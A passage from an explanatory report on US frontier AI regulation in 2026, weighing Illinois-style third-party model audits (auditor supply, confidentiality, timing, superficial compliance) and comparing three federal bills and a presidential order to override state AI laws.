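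Competent examiners may also be scarce. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that the field had no settled procedures or professional rules. The Business Software Alliance preferred that companies assess their own impacts. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues warn in their guidelines that a proper evaluation needs experts in fields ranging from cybersecurity to mental health, and should examine a company's internal incentives as well as its models.

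Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, replied that people move into a new market once there is work in it. The market for frontier model audits is also small. With perhaps eight large developers, Illinois needs eight audits a year, and an audit limited to catastrophic risk doesn't need a mental health expert. Finding independent auditors is harder, because many people with the right skills have worked for one of these developers or hope to. California's registry will help enforce professional rules, but it won't train auditors. Newsom's order moved the registry's opening from January 2029 to December 2027, a month before the first Illinois audits can begin.

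Developers also worry about secrecy, with good reason, because giving more outsiders access to a model creates more ways a thief might reach it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's own machines. Anthropic's proposal would forbid evaluators to copy or disclose confidential details but leave them free to publish almost anything else, including complaints about how the company treated them. This would serve the public better than Illinois's redacted report, provided someone other than the company decides what counts as confidential.

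Delay is mainly a problem with tests that a model must pass before release. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he feared that it would hold back innovation. The Illinois audit doesn't delay releases, but it may come too late to prevent harm. If a developer skips a promised test in January 2028, the auditor might not discover this until the end of the year, after the developer has released several newer models.

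An audit could also make people feel safer than they are. Bauer-Kahan fears that companies will test models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. O'Shaughnessy sees a risk in the requirements, because organisations that undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum. They are both partly right. A law that only requires an audit encourages superficial ones. A superficial audit becomes embarrassing if the law also specifies what the examiner must test and requires enough to be published for rival evaluators to criticise the work.

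Supporters of a transparency-first approach argue that a state should learn from reports before it writes standards. This is still a good argument against a full licensing system, but it is much weaker against audits like Illinois's, which mostly check whether the reports are true and so improve the evidence that transparency is supposed to supply. The events of 2026 have also changed some minds. Amodei wrote in June that it was "time to go beyond transparency", and by the end of September nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

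### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Transformer describes three main proposals as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
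| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would let officials see the most, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Obernolte supports the FRONTIER Act. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it in September.

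None of the three would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits if any of them passed. President Trump, by contrast, signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought to override state AI laws. California Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the order as a con in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). A president can't repeal a state statute by order, so Trump needs the courts or Congress to do it. Congress has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

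Like the federal whistleblower bill, these proposals will lapse if Congress does not pass them before January 2027. Scott Wiener will serve in the new Congress and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.
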